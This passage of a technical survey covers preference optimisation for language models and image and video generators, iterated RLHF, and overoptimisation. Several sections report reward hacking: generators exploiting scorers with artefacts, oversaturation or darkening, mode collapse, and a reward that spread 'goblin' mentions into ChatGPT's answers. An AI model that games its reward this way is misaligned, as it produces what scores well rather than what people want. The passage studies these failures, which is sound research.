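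With exact updates and a suitable schedule for $\eta$, the last policy's KL distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran only three rounds in their experiments. They also put eight answers through a knockout tournament, which takes 11 comparisons, and trained on the best and worst, whereas the derivation requires two random answers. When preferences form a cycle, the winner of a knockout depends on how the answers are paired.

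Related methods differ mainly in how they handle the win rate. Nash-MD, from the paper that proposed Nash learning, trains the policy against a blend of its current version and the reference, but this blend is hard to sample from exactly. Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) estimates each answer's win rate by comparing it with many others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. Its game has no KL penalty. Direct Nash optimisation also needs these win rates in theory, but its practical version uses the DPO loss instead, which makes it close to online DPO.

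### Where the gains come from

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these loops on a model based on Llama-3-8B, with two judges, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for response length.

| Method | Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
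| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Fresh data explains much of INPO's improvement. Iterative DPO, which also trains on new answers in each round, achieves nearly half of INPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Neither fresh data nor cycles in the preferences explain INPO's lead over iterative DPO. INPO is still 9.3 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.5 ahead on Arena-Hard when the judge is the reward model, which ranks answers by score and so can't produce a cycle. More likely causes are the squared loss, which has a finite target, and the moving anchor, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

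Switching INPO to the preference model raised its benchmark scores by 5.0 and 3.1 points. The gains could come from capturing cyclic preferences, but this kind of judge is also more accurate on reasoning. The benchmarks are poorly suited to testing the theory because they measure wins against one fixed set of answers, while a Nash policy is supposed to perform well against any opponent. A better test would train new policies to beat the Nash policy.

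### Looking for the policy's weak points

Like online DPO, INPO can learn only from answers that the policy writes. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which this severely slows learning. At $\beta = 0.02$, INPO still has at least a 90% chance of having made no substantial progress after as many as 6,700 comparisons. At $\beta = 0.01$, the same is true after as many as 1.8 billion comparisons.

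When answers have scores, a policy only needs to search for better ones, but in a game it must also prepare for opposing policies it has not been compared with. *Exploratory Nash preference optimisation* (ENPO) therefore trains a second policy to write answers for which the existing comparisons leave the most doubt about the main policy. It also adds a term that raises the probability of the main policy's own recent answers. This term, the reverse of XPO's exploration bonus, keeps the updates stable while the second policy explores.

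ENPO's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, and the bound does not depend exponentially on $1/\beta$. A variant called BENPO reduces the growth to $\log T$ but has to solve the two-player game exactly in every round. ENPO is also impractical for language models, partly because the number of samples per round grows with the cube of the round number.

Nan and colleagues tested a simplified version, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows averages over three training runs of three rounds each. The large-step runs used eight times the default step size and a quarter of the default KL penalty.

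| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default steps | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default steps | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, large steps | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, large steps | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO's best results are 2.1 and 4.3 points above INPO's, with standard deviations of about 2 points between runs. It has no advantage at the default settings, so its clearest benefit is that it still works with large steps, which make INPO fail. A reward model judged the answers during training, so this experiment didn't test cyclic preferences either.

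### Whether the majority should win

A policy that no other policy beats can still be unfair. If 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the first. In the college-admissions example, it would leave out the grant, just as a reward model would. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a policy should instead reflect groups in proportion to their size.

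The Nash policy can still be defended on the average benefit it delivers. Suppose each judge assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry model, where $k$ measures how reliably the judge picks the answer they value more. A policy's *distortion* is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the policy delivers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that reward-model training without a KL penalty has a distortion of at most order $k^2$. Halpern and colleagues add that its worst-case distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, while the Nash policy's is about $k/2$, the lowest that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per judge. The Nash policy's guarantee also holds with a KL penalty if we compare it with policies that stay equally close to the reference.

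That is an advantage, but a worst case of $k/2$ still allows large losses. The choice of candidates can also affect Nash policies. Adding a near-copy of an answer can change the equilibrium, although adding an exact copy makes no difference.

In the dripping tap example, the equilibrium gives each of the three judges their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. Each judge has a clear ranking, so starting with a question about whether the user can reach the valve would often work better than any fixed mixture of answers.

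## Image and video generators

DPO compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same finished output. This is easy with a language model, because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Most image and video generators build their outputs differently and don't provide a direct way to calculate the probability of a finished image.

### From noise to image

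A *diffusion model* learns to reverse damage. During training, software adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the prompt. *Flow matching*, which many recent generators use, blends an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ in a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

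The network receives the blend $x_t$ and learns to predict the direction $v = x_1 - x_0$. Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. At $t = 0.5$ the blend is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2, so going back half a unit gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original brightness. But the network receives only the 0.2, which many combinations of image and noise could have produced, so it predicts an average direction. The model therefore takes a short step, predicts again and repeats, often dozens of times.

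Calculating the probability of a finished image requires adding up the probabilities of every sequence of noisy images that could have led to it. *VGGRPO* (2026), a paper on video generation, notes that this sum is intractable, but that the probability of each step can be calculated exactly if the model draws that step from a normal distribution. Developers can train on the individual steps, replace the image's probability with a bound on it, or avoid probabilities by using the reward model's gradient.

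### Votes on images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app that gives people free images in exchange for their preferences. A user writes a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the loser with a new image, much like the knockout comparisons used for text. In a pilot, showing two images and allowing ties gave better agreement and kept users more engaged than showing four images, or two without ties.

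Kirstain and colleagues used the votes to train PickScore, a scorer based on CLIP, a network that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. On held-out votes, PickScore scored 70.5%, while random guessing scored 56.8% under the same rules, which give half a point for some ties. Human experts scored 68.0%, and the researchers call PickScore superhuman. But the test had only 500 examples, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and PickScore's lead over the experts could be due to chance. The experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, also didn't know what the original user had in mind.

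Other groups paid annotators. Under the annotation guide for *ImageReward* (2023), annotators assess the prompt, rate the images and then rank them. The first version of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) instead recorded users' choices from four images. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) compare these datasets with their own, HPD v3.

| Dataset | Who chose | Images | Pairs | Average agreement |
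|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Users | 99,000 | 25,000 | Not given |
| ImageReward | Annotators | 50,000 | 137,000 | Not given |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users | 638,000 | 584,000 | Not given |
| HPD v2 | 10 annotators per pair | 458,000 | 798,000 | 59.9% |
| HPD v3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | 76.5% |

Before working on HPD v3, annotators had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues take the higher agreement among HPD v3's annotators as a sign of better annotation. Easier pairs may also have raised agreement, because HPD v3 includes real photographs and images from 16 generators of very different ability. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) found that annotators agree less when two generators are similar in quality.

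*DPOK* (2023) found that ImageReward's scorer agreed with human judgments on 86% of image pairs that tested colour, 74% of those that tested counting, and 65% of those with complex prompts from real users.

HPSv3, the scorer trained on HPD v3, starts from a vision-language model, which reads both images and text. Like the distributional scorers for text, it predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score. Ma and colleagues trained it on annotated pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95%. This filter removes many labelling errors, but it also removes many close calls, which matter because a scorer used in training mostly compares similar images from one policy.

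### Denoising as a series of actions

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated every denoising step as an action. Their method, *denoising diffusion policy optimisation* (DDPO), works as follows:

1. The model generates an image, drawing each step at random from a normal distribution around the network's prediction, and the software saves every intermediate image.
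2. A scorer rates the finished image.
3. The software calculates the probability of each step and credits the final score to all of them.
4. The network updates to make the steps behind high-scoring images more probable, within the same kind of limit as in PPO.

A network might predict 0.50 for a pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the random draw might be 0.60. If the finished image scores well, the update moves the prediction towards 0.60. Moving it to 0.52 makes that draw 1.20 times as likely, which is the ratio at which PPO's limit applies when $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

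The scorer can be any program. In one experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. Trained with this reward, Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, learned to draw scenes it had never managed before, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the researchers hadn't asked for that. They suggest that animals doing human activities appear mostly as drawings in the original training data, or that the vision-language model recognises simple drawings more easily.

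Flow models need an extra change. After the initial noise, their steps are deterministic, so the training has no random choices to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add fresh noise at every step and correct the direction to compensate:

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)v\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. $\Delta t$ is negative because generation runs from $t = 1$ to $t = 0$. Substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$ shows that $x_t + (1-t)v$ equals $x_1$, the noise already in the image. The correction therefore removes some of the old noise to compensate for the new. In theory, the noisy images at every stage have the same distribution as before.

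The rest of the method is GRPO with 24 images per prompt. Training used 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which made it more than four times faster. The images had visible flaws, but comparing those made from the same prompt was still informative.

Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with an automatic checker that detects objects, counts them and checks their colours and positions. Accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark that uses this kind of checker, rose from 63% to 95%. In a separate run, accuracy at writing requested text inside images rose from 59% to 92%. Training a model to draw two to four objects also raised its accuracy on requests for five or six, from 13% to 48%.

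Liu and colleagues also compared training methods with the same group size. Flow-GRPO did best, followed by online DPO, which beat offline DPO. This agrees with the language-model experiments on fresh samples.

### Wins instead of scores

GRPO's rescaling can give nearly identical images very different advantages. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an *illusory advantage* and blame it for overoptimisation in image training. Their method has a judge compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's share of wins as its reward.

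The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, an open flow model, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images contain what the prompts describe. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators in 83% of 400 cases.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 |
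| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 |
| Wins calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 |
| Wins according to a pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 |

The fourth row uses the same scorer as the third and changes only the reward, from scores to wins. That change accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points by which the full method beats UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench. Most of the gain therefore comes from the judge, which sees both images together. Wang and colleagues put more weight on the switch to wins because it visibly reduced the drift towards dark images that UnifiedReward scores had caused.

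The illusory-advantage explanation is also incomplete. If eight nearly identical images score 0.700, 0.701 and so on up to 0.707, GRPO's rescaling gives them advantages from −1.53 to 1.53. Replacing the scores with win rates gives rewards from 0 to 1 in steps of one seventh, which rescale to the same advantages. Win rates help when one image has an unusual score. If seven images score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.71, the eighth's advantage is 2.65, whereas a clear winner under the win-rate method gets 1.53. The method therefore limits how much the policy can gain by finding an image that the scorer wildly overrates.

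With groups of eight, comparing all the pairs took 7 seconds per training step and scoring took 3 seconds. With groups of sixteen, comparing took 22 seconds and scoring took 5. Reversing a random 10% of the verdicts lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.5 to 67.9.

### A bound in place of the probability

*Diffusion-DPO*, which Wallace and colleagues proposed, trains on a fixed set of image pairs without a reward model. The derivation starts from the DPO loss and makes four changes:

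1. It replaces the probability of a finished image with the probability of a whole path from noise to image.
2. This puts an average over all possible paths inside the function $-\log\sigma$. Because that function is convex, moving the average outside can only raise the result. The new loss is therefore an upper bound on the old one, and it can be calculated one step at a time.
3. Each step follows a normal distribution, so the difference between two models' log-probabilities becomes a difference between squared prediction errors.
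4. The software doesn't run the model to get the noisy images. It simply adds noise to the finished ones.

Let $e^+$ be the squared error in predicting the noise added to the winning image, and $e^-$ the same for the losing image. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss in a compact form:

$$-\log\sigma(-\beta T\omega_t\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = (e^+_\theta - e^+_{\text{ref}}) - (e^-_\theta - e^-_{\text{ref}})$$

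The subscript $\theta$ marks the policy and "ref" marks the reference. $T$ is the number of steps, and $\omega_t$ weights each noise level. The loss falls when the policy gets better at denoising winners relative to losers.

Suppose all four errors start at 0.1000 and $\beta T\omega_t$ is 2,500. If the winner's error falls to 0.0998 and the loser's rises to 0.1002, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss falls by the same amount if the winner's error rises to 0.1002 and the loser's to 0.1006. In the second case the policy has become worse at producing both images, which is the image version of likelihood displacement. The tiny differences in error help explain why researchers use values of $\beta$ in the thousands for images, compared with about 0.1 for text.

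Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that Diffusion-DPO can overfit. In a toy problem with eight clusters of points, four of them preferred, long training made the model collapse onto part of the preferred data. Their remedy, *preference-guided diffusion*, keeps both the reference and a lightly trained model, and combines their noise predictions at every step:

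$$\epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

With $w = 1$ this is the DPO model, and a larger $w$ exaggerates what the model learned from the comparisons. The formula for the ideal update suggests that raising $w$ acts roughly like dividing $\beta$ by $w$, except that the developer can choose $w$ after training. Quality improved up to a $w$ of about 6 and then declined. Running two models doubles generation time, although the researchers also trained a single model to imitate the combination.

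A second version trains one copy of the model on winning images and another on losing ones, and uses the difference between their predictions as the guide.

### One verdict for every step

Diffusion-DPO, DDPO and Flow-GRPO all apply a judgment of the finished image to every step that produced it, so training can reinforce bad steps along with good ones. For example, an image may be preferred for its composition, which the early steps largely determine, even though the late steps distorted the hands.

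*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives every step the same advantage, and optimises groups of steps together. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) tries to give steps separate credit. Another approach is to compare intermediate images directly. People can't easily judge a half-denoised image, so this usually requires a scorer that can. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that such detailed feedback has improved alignment.

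Jiang and colleagues tested one of these methods, *step-by-step preference optimisation* (SPO), alongside their own on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The table shows how often each method's image scored higher than the original model's for the same prompt. CLIP measures only how well an image matches its prompt. The last column averages six scorers over two sets of prompts, and the other columns use 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

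| Method | PickScore | HPSv3 | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 67.9% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| Preference-guided diffusion | 78.8% | 73.6% | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| The same with separate winner and loser models | 80.0% | 77.1% | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| SPO | 89.4% | 96.0% | 33.3% | 76.9% |

SPO has the best average but matched two thirds of the prompts less well than the original model did. It also trains new scorers as the policy changes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of step-level comparisons. The PickScore column also calls for some caution because Jiang and colleagues trained their models on Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 900,000 pairs, and PickScore was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset.

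### Following the scorer's gradient

PickScore and similar scorers are neural networks, so software can calculate how changing each pixel would change the score. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, which *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) groups together, pass this information back through the denoising steps to the policy's weights. They use it to adjust the weights in the direction that raises each image's score, whereas DDPO finds better images by trial and error.

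The scorer has to be differentiable, which rules out a program that counts objects or measures file size. Backpropagating through many steps also takes a lot of memory.

Direct access to the gradient may also make a scorer easier to exploit, since the quickest way to raise a score can be to add a pattern that no person would notice or like. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this hypothesis to earlier work and cites DRaFT, which reported visual patterns specific to each reward and a loss of diversity. The 2026 paper's experiments with reinforcement learning produced unrealistic, artefact-heavy images under a wide range of rewards, so avoiding the scorer's gradient doesn't solve the problem.

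### Judging video

The same training methods work for video, because many video generators also denoise in steps. *VGGRPO*, for example, uses reinforcement learning to make scenes more geometrically consistent. Videos are harder to judge than images, since a clip can succeed in one respect and fail in another.

Suppose a video generator makes two clips from a prompt for a dog jumping over a fence. In one, the dog moves naturally but walks past the fence, and in the other it clears the fence but its legs flicker. A single vote doesn't show whether the judge cared more about the motion or the prompt. A developer can ask separate questions about visual quality, motion and fidelity to the prompt, and train a scorer for each. To keep the prompt from affecting the motion score, the developer can give the motion scorer only the clip and the fidelity scorer both the clip and the prompt.

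Averaging an image scorer's ratings across frames can't replace a motion score, because a frozen picture of a dog in mid-air could score well in every frame. Even with a motion score, too much weight on smoothness could teach the policy to generate less movement.

Liu and colleagues describe balancing realism, smoothness and coherence in video as an unsolved problem. They suggest using object detectors and trackers as automatic checks, but expect developers to also need better reward models. Generating new videos to compare also takes far more computation than generating new images.

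### Oversaturated, dark and all alike

Overoptimisation is often easy to see in images. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 scores, the scores kept rising, but image quality collapsed after about 160 steps and the colours became heavily oversaturated. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the scores also kept rising while the images gradually turned unnaturally dark.

When an image model is trained using one automatic scorer, other scorers may not detect the resulting flaws. The model trained with HPSv2 tended to produce oversaturated images and followed prompts less well than the original, yet PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetics scorer all rated it higher. Scorers trained on similar votes can share a bias toward vivid colour. Adding CLIP as a second training reward alongside HPSv2 reduced these problems but didn't eliminate them.

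Liu and colleagues measured what the KL penalty prevents. For a step drawn from a normal distribution, the penalty is the squared distance between the two models' predictions, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. In the table, DeQA rates technical image quality. The scores in both quality columns come from a separate set of varied prompts.

| Training task | KL penalty | Result on the task | DeQA | ImageReward |
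|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 63% objects, 59% text, 21.72 PickScore | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Objects, colours and positions | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text inside images | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

An automatic checker can therefore be a dangerous reward on its own, because it verifies that four giraffes are present but not that they look like a photograph. With the penalty, the model learned the task just as well and kept its image quality, though training took longer. The researchers conclude that the penalty does more than early stopping would, although it had seemed to do little more than that in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold-model experiments on text. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) also argues that early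 stopping avoids the collapse without addressing its causes.

Without the penalty, the PickScore runs failed in a different way. Image quality looked fine, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. The PickScore rows don't show this because DeQA and ImageReward score one image at a time.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the failure *preference mode collapse* and introduces a benchmark, DivGenBench, to measure it. In one example, a prompt for minimalist art produces an oily, over-rendered image. The paper attributes the collapse to biases in the reward model and proposes correcting them. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead adapt the penalty during training and give extra reward to good images that differ from the rest. They report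 more variety without slower learning.

Pooling the votes of people with different tastes can also favour a single style. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can learn individual preferences from it. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 users with the most comparisons, holding back 50 pairs from each to test the predictions. Most users of an image generator will have supplied far fewer votes than these users did.

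## What changes over many rounds

Each new policy generates the next batch of answers for judges to compare, so a habit that training rewards in one round appears more often in the following one. The reward model is then trained on that changed mix of answers. Once the reference model is refreshed, the habit no longer counts as a departure from it. Developers may also select some of the answers as examples for instruction tuning.

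### A habit that came back as training data

OpenAI found a loop of this kind in its own products (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

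OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. The company also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

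The habit could have spread through the weights that all prompts share, through reused outputs, or through both. OpenAI gives no separate figures for these routes, so the case shows that outputs become training data but not how much this contributed to the spread.

### The same scores, applied again

Even a perfectly accurate scorer can drive a policy to an extreme if the developer resets the reference to the latest policy each round. In the dripping-tap example at $\beta = 1$, two rounds with resets took the valve answer to 87%, and a third takes it to 95%:

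| Round | Valve, fixed reference | Valve, with resets | Sponge, with resets | Washers, with resets | Chance that two sampled answers differ, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 24% | 9% | 49% |
| 2 | 67% | 87% | 12% | 2% | 23% |
| 3 | 67% | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 9% |

The judges provide no new information after the first round, because the scores never change. By the end of the third round, 91% of randomly drawn pairs would contain the same answer twice, so the judges would have nothing to compare in those pairs.

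Errors compound in the same way. If a reward model mistakenly scores the sponge answer 0.2 above the valve answer, one round makes the sponge answer 1.2 times as likely as the valve answer. Ten rounds with resets make it 7.4 times as likely.

A developer can also refresh the reference only partly, by blending the latest policy with the original reference. The blended probabilities are $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, rescaled to sum to 1, where $\alpha$ is the latest policy's share. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the valve answer rises from 67% to 79% to 83% and levels off at 87%. In general, the policy settles at the same point as it would with a fixed reference and a KL weight of $\beta(1-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore has the same long-run effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

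In a similar compromise, Nie and colleagues train Meta's character chatbots against a reference that is a moving average of the model's initial and intermediate versions. This lets the policy move further than a fixed reference would, but $\beta$ alone no longer determines how tightly training restricts the policy.

### Running out of variety

Researchers usually measure the variety of a policy's answers by *entropy*, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, which is zero when the policy always gives the same answer. In the table above, resets reduce it from 1.10 to 0.83, 0.44 and 0.21. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the term *entropy collapse* for a rapid fall in entropy early in training, which hinders exploration and can stall learning. GRPO is especially vulnerable to this collapse because it learns only from differences within a group of answers.

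The objective itself favours this outcome. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty only limits how far a policy concentrates on the top-scoring answers.

Other proposed causes include PPO's clipping, the network's architecture and the dynamics of training, according to work cited in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026). The paper's own explanation is that random variation accumulates over a long run and gradually degrades the distribution that the policy is learning to match.

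In *Scaling Up RL*, a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 helped preserve entropy and made training more stable. An adaptive entropy bonus, which switches on and off to hold entropy near a target, also helped but required careful tuning.

Entropy can fail to show that an image generator's outputs are becoming less varied. If a flow model draws each denoising step from a normal distribution with a preset amount of noise, the entropy of that step depends only on the noise. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) shows that this entropy stays constant while the images grow visibly alike. Developers therefore have to check variety by comparing the finished images.

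### Four rounds with a simulated judge

A real loop also retrains the reward model, which may correct earlier mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. Most of their reward models had 70 million parameters, and some had 160 million. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

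1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the winner.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons.
3. They trained the policy on its scores with 6,000 steps of PPO and a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$).

They varied what each round kept from the earlier ones, and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
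|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest batch, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward models | Latest one, average score, lowest score, or averaged weights | Combining models helped little at 70 million parameters and more at 160 million |
| Policy | Restart from the instruction-tuned model, continue from the latest policy, or start between two earlier policies | Restarting was most reliable |

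After one round, a policy that moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point had a negative gold score. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the instruction-tuned model kept positive scores at the same distance. Pooling all the comparisons gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

The advantage of pooling seems to come mainly from the amount of data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four batches to learn from. Training on a one-batch-sized sample drawn from all four worked only slightly better than training on the latest batch alone. All three versions collected the same number of new verdicts, so pooling required more training time but no extra labels.

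Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. Once such a policy had overoptimised, it couldn't recover with later reward models, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Restarted policies trained on the same kind of sampled data improved every round. Moving the starting point only part of the way towards the latest policy also produced steady improvement, but the worst runs couldn't recover. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failures partly to falling entropy.

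Gains flattened after three rounds, and every version still showed some overoptimisation. The researchers also explain why the process isn't guaranteed to converge. They call a reward model *performatively stable* if it would stay the same when retrained on the answers of a policy optimised for it. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a reward model only if small changes in the scores cause small changes in the policy's answers, and PPO doesn't ensure that.

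These models are tiny by current standards, and the weak penalty made overoptimisation likely. Restarting may matter less when overoptimisation is less likely. Dong and colleagues' recipe continued from the latest weights for three rounds with no visible harm, but it kept the reference fixed and used a much stronger reward model. Restarting also repeats the earlier policy training in every round and may not get as far.

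### Fifteen versions in production

Meta's chatbot programme offers evidence at a realistic scale. Its developers started again from Llama 3.1 70B for each version and trained the reward models on all the comparisons collected so far. This resembles the best combination in the simulation. However, their instruction-tuning data included high-scoring answers from recent models, so patterns in one version's answers could still carry over to the next.

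The table shows how accurately four successive reward models predicted annotators' choices in finished conversations. Each row adds one batch to the training data.

| Latest batch in training | Tested on September | October | November | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
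| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model that was right 72% of the time on its newest batch was right only 56% to 62% of the time on the next. In live chats, accuracy on future batches was between 50% and 55%, close to chance. The product changed between batches as well as the policy, which may explain some of the drop. Adding new batches didn't noticeably reduce accuracy on old ones, which Nie and colleagues credit partly to consistent annotation guidelines.

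Prompts taken from conversations can also go out of date, because they contain the model's earlier replies. In an A/B test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations increased depth of engagement by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, compared with prompts from earlier versions.

Version 12 was the clearest failure. Its win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% under the reward model for user traffic, but only 43.7% under the one for internal conversations. Breadth of engagement barely changed, and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60%, with a ceiling of 65%. Engagement improved again in the next three versions. One clear failure is little evidence for that exact ceiling, but the check takes little effort and needs no new labels.

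### Oscillation

If preferences form a cycle, repeated training may never settle. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a loop in which each round reaches the exact solution of the IPO loss:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{\,\eta\,P(y \text{ beats } \mu_t)}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

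Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution that supplies the answers for comparison. The *on-policy share* $\lambda$ is the fraction of these answers that comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed source, $\pi_0$. As before, $\alpha$ is the latest policy's share of the reference. The *update strength* $\eta$ is the inverse of the KL weight $\beta$, so $\eta = 10$ corresponds to $\beta = 0.1$.

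Suppose the valve answer beats sponge 80% of the time, sponge beats washers 80% of the time, and washers beats valve 80% of the time. The original reference and the fixed source both give each answer one third, which is also the balanced policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\lVert A \rVert < 1$$

where $A$ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry, and $\lVert A \rVert$ is the most that it can stretch a vector. For this cycle, $\lVert A \rVert = 0.3\sqrt{3} \approx 0.52$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, convergence is guaranteed when $\eta\lambda$ is below about 1.9.

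They also prove that the balanced policy is unstable if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\eta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

where $a$ is the winning margin above one half, here 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens when $\eta\lambda$ exceeds 5. Between 1.9 and 5, policies that start near the balance return to it, but the guarantee doesn't cover every starting point.

The next table shows the rule applied with $\alpha = 0.5$ and fully on-policy sampling ($\lambda = 1$), starting from a policy that favours the valve answer. Each cell gives the percentages for valve, sponge and washers.

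| Round | Moderate updates ($\eta = 1.5$) | Strong updates ($\eta = 6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 20 / 20 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 1 | 46 / 22 / 32 | 41 / 11 / 48 |
| 2 | 38 / 26 / 37 | 17 / 20 / 62 |
| 3 | 34 / 29 / 37 | 10 / 52 / 38 |
| 4 | 32 / 32 / 36 | 21 / 63 / 15 |
| 5 | 32 / 33 / 35 | 55 / 36 / 9 |
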